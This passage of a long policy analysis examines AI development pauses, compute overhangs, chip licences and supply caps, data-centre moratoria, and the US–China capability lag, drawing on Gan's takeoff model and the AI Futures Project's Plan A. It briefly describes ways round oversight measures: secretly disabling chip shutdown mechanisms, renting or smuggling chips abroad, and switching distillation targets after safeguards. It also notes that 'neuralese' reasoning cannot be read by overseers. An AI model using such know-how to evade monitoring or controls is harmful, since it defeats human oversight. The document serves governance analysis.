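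A licence gives a chip an allowance of computation. When the chip has used it up, it slows down or stops until a regulator approves more, and this works even without an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on remotely. A regulator could impose a pause by refusing to renew licences, but a licence that only counts calculations doesn't distinguish inference from training, so regulators would still need auditors to enforce a 70% floor for customers.

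Limits on networking come closer to separating the two uses, because a large training run needs many chips to exchange data quickly, while smaller groups can serve customers. But this difference is shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between groups of chips. A limit strict enough to prevent training today might therefore stop working during a long slowdown.

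The most direct way to keep chips serving customers would be to modify them so that they can only run inference. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop such a modification in advance, along with network taps that let inspectors monitor the data passing between chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the technology for monitoring data centres under the project's international plan would take one to two years to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more sceptical and notes that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Even a perfect modification would leave chips useful for some capability research, since generating data and letting a model attempt practice tasks both count as inference.

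Physical modifications could shrink the reserve if they took a long time to undo. Suppose a company under Gan's floors could convert only a tenth of its chips back to general use each month. Its research share would rise from 7.7% to 17.7% in the first month, making research about 1.5 times as fast, and would take more than four months to return to 50%. Regulators and rivals would have some warning, and research would speed up steeply over several months instead of all at once. A licence gives no such protection, because whoever controls it can release every chip on the same day.

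Companies' hardware purchases might also make the change harder to reverse. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits them. A company that expected to use most of its compute for customers for many years could choose hardware designed for inference, which would be less useful for training if the rule ended early. It would do this only if it believed the floors would last. Otherwise, it would keep buying chips that can do both.

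All of these controls are weaker against an owner who has time to prepare. Forethought warns that a country planning to break an agreement could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms on its chips beforehand. Other countries might not find out until they tried to use those mechanisms.

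## Would limits on chips and data centres prevent the build-up?

Limits on chips and data centres address an overhang directly, because hardware can't build up during a pause if the world's stock of compute stops growing. But better methods can still accumulate, and the supply of hardware can recover once the limit ends. How well the limits work depends largely on which part of the supply chain a government restricts and how long that part takes to rebuild.

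### What a slower supply does to catch-up

In Gan's model, 5.2 months of delay survive a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period if compute keeps doubling every six months. If compute growth halves during the pause and then returns to normal, the developer resumes with twice the compute and 1.41 times the research capacity. The time it still needs, u months, satisfies

1.41 × (2^(u/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

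This gives u = 14.4, so the takeoff period ends at month 26.4.

| Supply during a 12-month pause | Compute when the pause ends | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 4 times | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2 times | 8.4 months |
| Stops growing | unchanged | 12 months |

Only the total growth during the pause matters here. A freeze that took effect only after six months, because chips already on order kept arriving, would also preserve 8.4 months.

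A limit on the supply of compute slows AI even without a pause on research. Suppose governments freeze the stock of compute for the first 12 months of the takeoff period but let developers do any research they like. By the same equations, the period ends 7.1 months late, which is a longer delay than a year without any research causes if chips keep piling up. The delay from a freeze is about three months when the freeze ends and would approach 12 months for capabilities far in the future, because developers stay a year behind on hardware. After a pause, the delay shrinks as developers use their extra chips.

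Longer limits have much larger effects, which depend on how much research speeds up with more compute. The next table assumes that each limit lasts for the whole takeoff period and that developers keep putting half of their compute into capability research. The last column uses the best guess in the AI Futures Project's notes for further work on *Plan A*. As before, applying that guess to Gan's equations gives only a rough estimate.

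| Supply of compute | Takeoff period if ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast (Gan) | Takeoff period if it makes research 6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months | 25 months |
| Frozen | 32 months | 45 months |
| Cut by nine tenths, then frozen | 8 years | 22 years |

The more AI progress depends on compute, the more catch-up is possible after a limit on using compute ends, and the more a limit on the supply of compute slows progress. People who worry most about an overhang therefore have the strongest reason to prefer supply limits.

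A freeze also adds more time late in the takeoff period than compute floors do. On Gan's assumptions, developers spend 7.6 months in the upper half of the capability scale under a freeze, compared with 3.8 under floors and 2.9 at full speed. The extra months help only if safety researchers use them well, and a freeze does not shift any compute to them. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 76% with frozen chips, but lowers it to 70% when compute keeps growing. As before, this assumes that rushing adds no danger of its own.

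### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes half of the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

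As explained earlier, their model treats compute as the source of progress in both training and methods. It also assumes that each improvement in methods is harder to find than the last. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, the model settles into a simple relationship:

growth of time horizon = η × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here η is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which the efficiency of methods rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. The paper uses estimates of about 0.45 for η and 0.95 for r. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the time horizon doubles every seven months, close to the historical rate. If compute only doubles each year, half that growth rate, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

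A separate calculation is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 for commercial reasons. AI would then complete one-month tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years from the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. The forecast includes no government limits on chips, so the four-year delay is not an estimate of a particular policy's effect.

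The dates are also outdated because they assume a starting trend that was too slow. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Unless compute growth sped up to match, the faster pace also casts doubt on the strict link between compute growth and progress.

The model's most important assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The main difference from Gan's model is that they rule out an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If compute is frozen, methods in their model improve ever more slowly, and progress eventually fades. In Gan's model, better AI makes research ten times as productive, so developers still complete the takeoff period in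 under three years. A supply limit might therefore nearly stop AI progress if it takes effect before AI can do most research, but only slow it afterwards.

### Factories and the machines inside them

A few companies make nearly all the hardware that frontier AI needs, so governments could limit its production. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could cap the output of AI hardware at TSMC and the three big memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and audit their sales.

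The stock of chips would keep growing under a cap on production, but more slowly. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the chips added in the latest year make up about 70% of everything in use. If a cap held production at that year's level, the stock would grow 2.4-fold over two years, compared with 11-fold on the old trend. The overhang from a 24-month cap on training would fall from 1.0 orders of magnitude to 0.4. To remove it entirely, governments would have to stop all sales except replacements. They would also have to measure those replacements by computing power rather than number of chips, because each new generation does more per chip.

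Limits on the machines that make chips would be easier to check. Factories get most of their advanced equipment from one Dutch company, ASML, and wait 12 to 18 months for delivery, according to Epoch AI. The Dutch government could stop exports by refusing licences. But existing machines would continue to produce chips, so a ban on new machines would at first only slow the growth of output. It would also affect people outside frontier AI, because the same factories make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

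A cap on AI chips alone would cost everyone else less, but regulators would need to define an AI chip, and readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether they could. One pointed out that AI and computer graphics both consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so a chip that can do one can do the other. Others replied that specialised AI chips can be identified from their specifications because they multiply much larger blocks of numbers at once, and that training on graphics cards costs about ten times as much. One reader looked into renting out a gaming card for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity.

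That suggests a workable line exists today. It might not last, because manufacturers would design chips that fell just below it. Consumer hardware is also improving, and developers would have a new reason to find ways to train AI on it. Under *Plan A*, governments might cap consumer hardware too, or require designs that cannot train AI, if production were on course to reach about twice its current level.

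Neither kind of cap affects chips already in data centres. Frontier developers could also get more compute from a fixed world stock by outbidding other users. The leading developers' combined share of that stock was probably less than half at the end of 2025, so they could at least double their supply without any new chips. A production cap would therefore need to be combined with a limit on each developer's share to stop frontier AI from growing by taking compute from other users.

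### Limits on each country's chips

The AI Futures Project lists "GPU arms control" among the alternatives to *Plan A* that it would like someone to work out in detail. Countries would agree to limit either the number of AI chips they hold or the number they add each year, much as nuclear powers have agreed to limit weapons. The group thinks that slowing AI mainly by limiting compute rather than algorithms might be easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track algorithms, which are only information.

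A limit on the number of chips a country holds would directly restrict the overhang. Once a country reached its limit, it could install new chips only by retiring old ones, and inspectors would have to confirm that the old ones were gone. A limit on yearly additions is less demanding, since governments keep all the chips they have, but the stock continues to grow. Both limits depend on an accurate initial count, because if a country hides chips before the first inspection, every later figure will be wrong.

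Within each country, the government could divide the total through cap and trade, which *Plan A* includes for new compute. The government would issue a fixed number of permits that companies could buy and sell. Trading keeps the cost down because chips go to the companies that value them most. Those companies may well be frontier developers, so if the aim was to slow AI research, the permits would also need to limit how the chips are used.

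An agreement of this kind also benefits rivals that have both paused. Gan finds that as compute grows, a country has less time to respond when its rival secretly resumes development. Holding compute fixed on both sides would stop that time from shrinking.

### Data-centre moratoria

Chips need buildings, power and cooling, so local authorities can limit compute without controlling chip factories. In April 2026, legislators in Maine voted to ban the construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but Hindustan Times reports that lawmakers in more than ten other American states were considering similar measures. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025.

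The main complaint behind these measures was that data centres would push up household electricity bills. They were not an attempt to slow frontier AI. The rules would still cover sites as large as those frontier developers use, since the 20-megawatt threshold is less than a tenth of what xAI's Colossus needed in 2025. But a developer can build in another state, and the ban would also apply to companies that want to run ordinary cloud services.

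Whether a moratorium reduces the world's compute depends on what is scarcest. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the same newspaper that there were too few chips to fill the data centres then being built. If so, a modest cut in construction would mean fewer empty buildings but almost as many working chips. It would start to reduce compute only when space became scarcer than chips.

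A national or worldwide moratorium could do that, but it might create a different reserve. If factories kept making chips, the chips would pile up in warehouses, ready to use once new data centres were built. Operators could also replace old chips in existing data centres with new ones that do more computation for the same electricity. A moratorium that allowed such replacements would limit power consumption more tightly than computing capacity.

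### Dismantling the supply chain

Some supporters of a very long pause want governments to dismantle the advanced chip industry. In one version, the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the leading factories, and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for making those machines and disperse the teams who know how to use it. Inspectors would then look for new factories, which are much harder to hide than research.

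Limits on chips and data centres are the only policy here designed to reduce the number of chips already installed. One supporter of heavy restrictions on compute guesses that the restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years without further measures, and the 22-year figure in the table above falls within that range. The guess depends on the assumption that methods improve slowly without chips.

This policy would do far more economic damage than a cap. Governments would have to compensate the owners, stock markets would fall sharply, and the world would lose its source of advanced processors for every other purpose. The policy could also greatly increase a secret project's share of the world's compute. A secret project with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have less than 1% of the world's compute in early 2026. If governments destroyed 99% of the rest, it would have about 40% of what remained. It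 could then work for years on better methods while negotiators argued over how to restart AI development.

### Holding hardware still and advancing through software

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of *Plan A*, suggests a less drastic way to avoid an overhang. Governments would ban the construction of more compute and chip factories, and developers would slowly improve AI through better methods. *Plan A* would instead have the United States and China restrain software progress from about 2030 but continue to build compute, which would grow about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040.

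Limits on chips and data centres would prevent a large build-up of computing power. If the agreement failed, developers would have roughly the chips they started with. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* broadly supports this. In its short-timeline scenario, more investment and a pause in software efficiency gains can each greatly raise the maximum speed of a later takeoff, because developers can run more AI researchers when it begins. Work on using finished models more effectively could lower that maximum.

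The strongest argument for adding compute instead is that it may produce safer systems. With plenty of chips, developers can run very large models that reason in written words, which people can read. If chips are scarce, they may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", long strings of internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback. He replies that developers will have to learn to make neuralese systems safe eventually, and that they could use the readable systems they already have to help. Under *Plan A*, the readable systems would be more capable when that work began.

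Software also leaks more easily than hardware, since a spy can copy a training method but not a data centre. Progress through software therefore helps hidden projects more than progress through hardware does. Growth in legal compute also shrinks hidden projects' share of the total, so after 100-fold growth the secret project with 100,000 chips would have about 1/15,000 of the world's compute. To limit what hidden projects gain from software, Davidson suggests better security, a preference for methods that only work on a large scale, and software tailored so closely to legal projects' chips that it runs badly on others. The last two would help only if researchers could steer discovery towards such methods, and *Plan A*'s notes list as an open question how to encourage this.

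Davidson is unsure which path is safer, but he argues for starting with software because it keeps the other choice open. If developers find that they cannot make neuralese systems safe, governments can lift the ban and add compute, though building it will take time. If governments start with hardware and find that they cannot enforce the agreement, they have to destroy data centres and factories worth vast sums, which the owners would resist. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

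The argument is persuasive about hardware, but it treats software progress as easier to reverse than it is. Governments can delay building a data centre until they understand the danger better, but they cannot make researchers or spies forget a method. If developers spend five years finding more efficient methods and governments then switch to adding hardware, developers will get more out of every new chip. Starting with software lets governments add compute later, but they lose the chance to add it while methods are still weak. It is the better first step if governments expect to keep secrets well and doubt that they can enforce limits on use. If secrets are likely to leak anyway, it loses much of its advantage.

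### Getting more from the chips that remain

Even with a perfect freeze, existing chips would become more useful, though how much more is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain from better methods, the same as the estimate used earlier, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Progress would probably be slower under a freeze, since researchers would have no additional compute for experiments. Scarcity would also tend to speed progress up, because companies that cannot buy more chips have more to gain from making AI efficient. In March 2026, during the chip shortage, Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, and shares in memory makers briefly fell. The timing alone does not show that the shortage led Google to develop it.

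If chip supply is the only limit, developers can use more efficient methods at once, so these methods speed up AI during the limit and little is left unused to create an overhang. If large training runs are also capped, better methods accumulate as an algorithmic overhang, which a freeze on chips does nothing to stop.

High prices also attract investment in whatever the limit does not cover. AI agents rely more on ordinary central processors than chatbots do, and demand for those processors helped to more than double Intel's market value in the six months to April 2026. Elon Musk announced a "Terafab" that he says will produce more computing power a year than the whole semiconductor industry does now, although it is unlikely to start before 2028 and may not get enough machines. A cap on only graphics processors, or only a few manufacturers, would give investors a strong reason to fund substitutes.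 Limits on manufacturing equipment are harder to avoid in this way, because rival designs for advanced chips need similar machines.

### How fast supply could rebound

A supply limit is less dangerous than a use limit if it ends suddenly, because lifting it doesn't produce any chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each way of getting more compute takes:

| Way of getting more compute | Typical time |
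|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Fit more machines in an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates a longer time for a new factory than TSMC's two to three years because it counts permits and other delays as well as construction.

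These delays apply both when a limit is imposed and when it is lifted. If a government bans new chip factories today, those under construction will still open, so the ban may not much affect the stock of chips for several years, which is too late for a one-year pause. A ban on chip deliveries takes effect within months, but suppliers could also resume deliveries within months of its end. A government that wanted to slow the build-up quickly and keep it from rebounding quickly afterwards would need both measures, and would have to restrict factories long before it expected to need the effect.

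The size of the rebound depends on what manufacturers do during a ban. Suppose a ban on AI chip sales lasts two years. If factories can then produce only as much as in the year before the ban, the world's stock of AI chips grows by about 70% in the first year after it. If manufacturers keep expanding capacity at the pre-ban rate, they can make 25 times the original stock in that year. The overhang would then consist of unused factory capacity instead of unused chips. Few companies would pay for so much idle capacity without a firm date for the end of the ban, and chipmakers were cautious about expanding even during the boom of 2026. But they might keep designs, sites and orders for machines ready, which would remove some of the usual delay in expanding production.

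Pent-up demand would first raise prices. Customers who had waited two years would compete for the first deliveries, and frontier developers could afford to outbid many of them, so the developers' compute could jump well before the world's stock recovered. More money would also speed up construction, though the 2026 shortage suggests that this would take time.

With exceptional effort, data centres can be built faster than is typical. xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when most projects of that kind take a year or more. xAI had chips to install, so its example is a better guide to how fast developers could rebound after a data-centre moratorium than after a ban on chip production. Epoch AI thinks that robots and AI-designed projects could shorten construction, though it calls this very speculative. If a supply limit ended during the takeoff period, developers might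 have AI systems able to help with that work, and the rebound would then be faster than it would be at today's building speeds.

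## If only one country slows, do the compute and the lead move elsewhere?

If the United States alone limited AI development, chips could go to foreign companies, researchers could follow them, and foreign developers could close the gap in capability. The debate is mostly about China, whose companies are the closest rivals to American ones. There is good evidence about chips, some about capability, and very little about researchers.

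### Chips

During the 2026 shortage, buyers were waiting for every advanced chip. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that when a chip doesn't go to China, another customer buys it, usually an American one. If American frontier developers bought fewer chips, other waiting customers would probably buy most of the chips they gave up. Chinese companies could buy them only as far as US export controls allow, and since 2022 those controls have required a licence to ship the best chips to China.

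Renting chips abroad became the main way around the controls. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the rented share of all Chinese compute at nearly a quarter and the smuggled share at another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

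Since 19 November 2026, a US rule targeting these rentals has required suppliers to get a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. The rule already seems to have had an effect, since *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres.

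As first issued, however, the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States. If Washington capped frontier training at home without closing this gap, American cloud companies would have spare chips that Chinese developers could legally rent. ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify whether the rule covers these data centres but doubts that they will enforce it strictly. Officials will judge applications case by case, with no stated criteria, and an exemption for systems that recommend content could become a large loophole.

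American developers could move their own compute abroad too. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments each month. A domestic cap would therefore have to cover a company's data centres everywhere, or the company could continue its research in Malaysia.

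Export controls will matter less as China makes more of its own chips. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise just because fewer foreign chips reach China, so it doesn't show that China will have enough. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and only a fifth of the advanced memory produced by the Chinese company CXMT is usable. If an American slowdown lasted a year or two, well-enforced controls would probably keep most of the chips it freed up from reaching China. A much longer slowdown would give China time to build its own supply.

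### Researchers

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, and more of those who study in China now stay there to work. If American rules left researchers with little compute, some might find a job in China more attractive.

The shortage of compute is currently a bigger problem for Chinese employers than for American ones. A Shanghai investor warns that top engineers could leave China for places with more computing power if the new controls deprive them of chips. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, so they could lose most of it and still offer researchers more. A complete pause would be different, because researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have to leave the country. The pauses of 2026 lasted only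 weeks and gave researchers little reason to move.

### How far behind China is

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to define the gap between American and Chinese AI. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Researchers can measure the first but have to forecast the second, which shows how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up.

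Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap with an index that combines many tests. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The index uses public release dates, and OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, so it probably understates the American lead.

A late-2026 ChinaTalk analysis of how an American slowdown would affect China uses this and similar estimates to put China six to seven months behind. It then draws on IFP's work to estimate how far behind China would be if its developers could not follow the United States. IFP calculates from past gains in capabilities with compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates, from the few available experiments, that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the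 outputs of American models. ChinaTalk adds a little for other kinds of following and arrives at a lag of 13 to 14 months without any following.

In the AI Futures Project's own judgment, the American lead is four to eight months, and China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | China's present lag | Test scores and release dates |
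| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | China's present lag | Epoch AI's and similar estimates |
| ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 months | The lag if China could not follow | IFP's compute comparison, plus judgment |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | China's present lag | Judgment |
| AI Futures Project | About 12 months | Time to catch a halted United States | Judgment |

ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months and the AI Futures Project's year measure different things, though the figures are similar. ChinaTalk's figure is for a hypothetical China that could never copy American work. The AI Futures Project starts from China's actual position, which already reflects years of copying, and assumes China can keep learning from the models that the halted country has released.

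### Why followers slow down too

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. One way these developers follow the leader closely is distillation, which Toner (2026) defines in US Senate testimony as prompting a model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. In a study published in July 2026, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

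Companies at the frontier have no better model to copy, so they rely on costly reinforcement learning. Their followers can copy the leaders' models, adopt methods the leaders have already shown to be efficient, and buy the same training material for less a few months later. They also get ideas from published research, gossip and theft. If American companies stopped improving their models, all of these sources of progress would gradually run out.

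Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected from its models by 90% to 99%. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed insiders, such safeguards helped delay the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.ai and slowed its rival Moonshot. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

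The chip rule arrived at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests one way to do so in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), where "SI" means AI. He expects the limits on distillation to affect updates to existing models first, and the limits on compute to have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagship models.

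One insider said Moonshot responded to the safeguards by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A slowdown by only one or two American companies would therefore do little to slow China. Some Chinese companies are also trying to depend less on American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned its AI researchers from distilling other companies' models because copying could narrow the gap with rivals but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them.

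Successful safeguards against copying make the American lead longer, perhaps closer to 13 months than to seven. But they also make China's pace depend less on America's, which weakens the claim that China would slow down with the United States. Supporters of a unilateral slowdown therefore can't count on the full benefit of both a longer lead and a Chinese slowdown.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

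ChinaTalk's author considers two ways the United States might act alone. The first is to restrict what companies put into AI research, such as by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate the work. The author expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not erase it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing alone. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Suppose Gan's compute floors cut the share of American compute used for research from 50% to 7.7% while China made no change. The American advantage in research compute would shrink from 16-fold to about 2.5-fold, and the lead it supports from 13 months to about four. Copying would reduce the lead further. Ordinary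 safety rules would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at perhaps 1% to 2%, and losing 2% of compute would shorten the lead by about three days by the same estimate.

ChinaTalk's other scenario is a delay in release, in which companies keep building models but test them for longer before selling them. If copying moves Chinese developers ahead by about six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six, Chinese developers get each model to copy about six months later. The gap between the best public models might then hardly change, and the gap between the best models, including unreleased ones, might grow. This policy builds up no reserve of compute, but only because companies keep using their chips for frontier research. It gives evaluators more time with each model but doesn't slow the growth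 of capabilities.

Both scenarios assume that Chinese spies cannot steal the unreleased models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government. If that is right, racing to build a very powerful model could give it to China almost at once, and slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

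Gan adds a second country to the takeoff model used earlier. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's main case. When the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to learn. It has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, so catching up takes longer than the original lag suggests.

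If both countries' research speeds were constant, the relationship would be

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. Gan assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, a ratio of 2. This requires u to be about 3.9, which means that 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81% at the start.

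Gan takes the 12-month lag from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not independently confirm that estimate. It shows how dependent the follower must be if the estimate is right, and the result is sensitive to the assumed lag. By the same formula, a lag of eight months would imply 58% dependence, and a lag of four months 94%.

IFP's comparison of compute suggests a somewhat stronger follower than the one in Gan's main case. Gan assumes that the follower's own research achieves what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas a 16-fold disadvantage would leave China with about 6% of American compute. If Chinese researchers used that compute as well as American ones, their own research would be nearly twice as fast as Gan assumes. In a variation of the model with a follower of about this strength, the catch-up time is nine months.

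A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could on its own. In Gan's main case, the leader can do this with 0.86% of its compute. If the follower had 6% of the leader's compute, the leader would need about 3%. At these minimum shares, though, the follower ends up right behind, and the leader has almost no time to react to a surprise.

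### When restraint in one country raises global risk

Gan then calculates the probability that either country's AI causes a catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgment of a 75% risk for a single country at full speed, and assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. In the main version, he also assumes that all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period.

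| Leader's policy | Global probability of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Global probability if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Floors with 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Model-age rule | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

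A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger in any month below a set level. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the model-age rule reduces it to 68%. With a rival, both policies lead to a worse outcome than an unrestricted race does.

This is because both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so for months two countries run very dangerous AI instead of one. An early pause happens while both countries' systems are weaker. In this model, it works partly because of the overhang, since the leader resumes with the compute it has accumulated and can finish before the follower spends long at the most dangerous levels.

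The estimated benefit of a pause depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can protect everyone. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until its own takeoff ends, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the global probability only from 99% to 94%. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the probability after the pause would fall to 47%. A country that doubts it could protect the world by finishing first would therefore have good reason to share its safety research.

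### The case against slowing alone

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month counts. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government estimate that the gap between leading Chinese open models and the frontier shrank from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, Sacks said this showed that the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation.

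Kimi K3 is weak evidence that China would keep up without American help. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models, although Moonshot attributes the model's performance to its own design changes. A joint American and British assessment found it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. Some estimates had the gap widening to as much as nine months by the end of the year.

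In a stronger version of the argument, AI is dangerous and the lead is time to save for later. IFP wants to extend the lead so that the United States has more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States and its allies stop distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Both could see an early slowdown as wasting months of the lead that would be more useful once AI was doing most of the research. By then, China might also have enough chips of its own to keep advancing without learning from American models.

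This is a serious objection to slowing down years before the dangerous stage. It is weaker once that stage begins, because the lead was saved for use then. In Gan's main case, the leader does best to pause as soon as AI can fully automate software engineering. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government planning to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the right moment only after more dangerous systems exist.

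### Pressure to release the reserve

The AI Futures Project responds to the fear of losing by saying that the United States could "speed up again to stay ahead" if Chinese dominance became imminent, which would mean releasing the overhang. In Gan's main case, when the two countries are level, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so a leader that restarted in time would soon pull away.

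The reserve is therefore a form of insurance for a country that slows alone. This gives the country a reason to prefer use limits, which leave the chips available, over a domestic limit on supply, which would reduce both the reserve and the country's advantage in compute.

But relying on this insurance makes a sudden release more likely. The end of the slowdown would depend on the rival's progress, whether or not safety researchers were ready. Companies would also have reason to move compute from customers to research, which would further speed up the catch-up.

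The government would have to decide whether to resume development well before the rival caught up, because restarting research and completing a large training run take time. If that took four months and the rival needed 12 to catch up, the government would have eight months to decide, or five if the rival needed only nine.

Officials would make this decision with poor information. New models appear every few weeks or months, so the visible gap changes in jumps, and companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Kimi K3 seemed to match the best American models until governments tested it. A similar launch during a pause could persuade a government to lift every limit at once, even if the rival was still six months behind.

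A longer lead would reduce this pressure. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan does not estimate what either would cost or whether it is feasible. The 2026 rules on rented chips will show how far a government can slow the growth of a follower's research capacity.

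## Can an international pause hold while compute keeps growing?

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to worry about a rival that was still racing. But each would have to check that the other had stopped, and every chip added during the pause would let a country that cheated advance faster. The most detailed proposal for such an agreement, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, would still let the world's compute grow about 10,000-fold.

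### What Plan A recommends

The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario running to 2040, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the group gives the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

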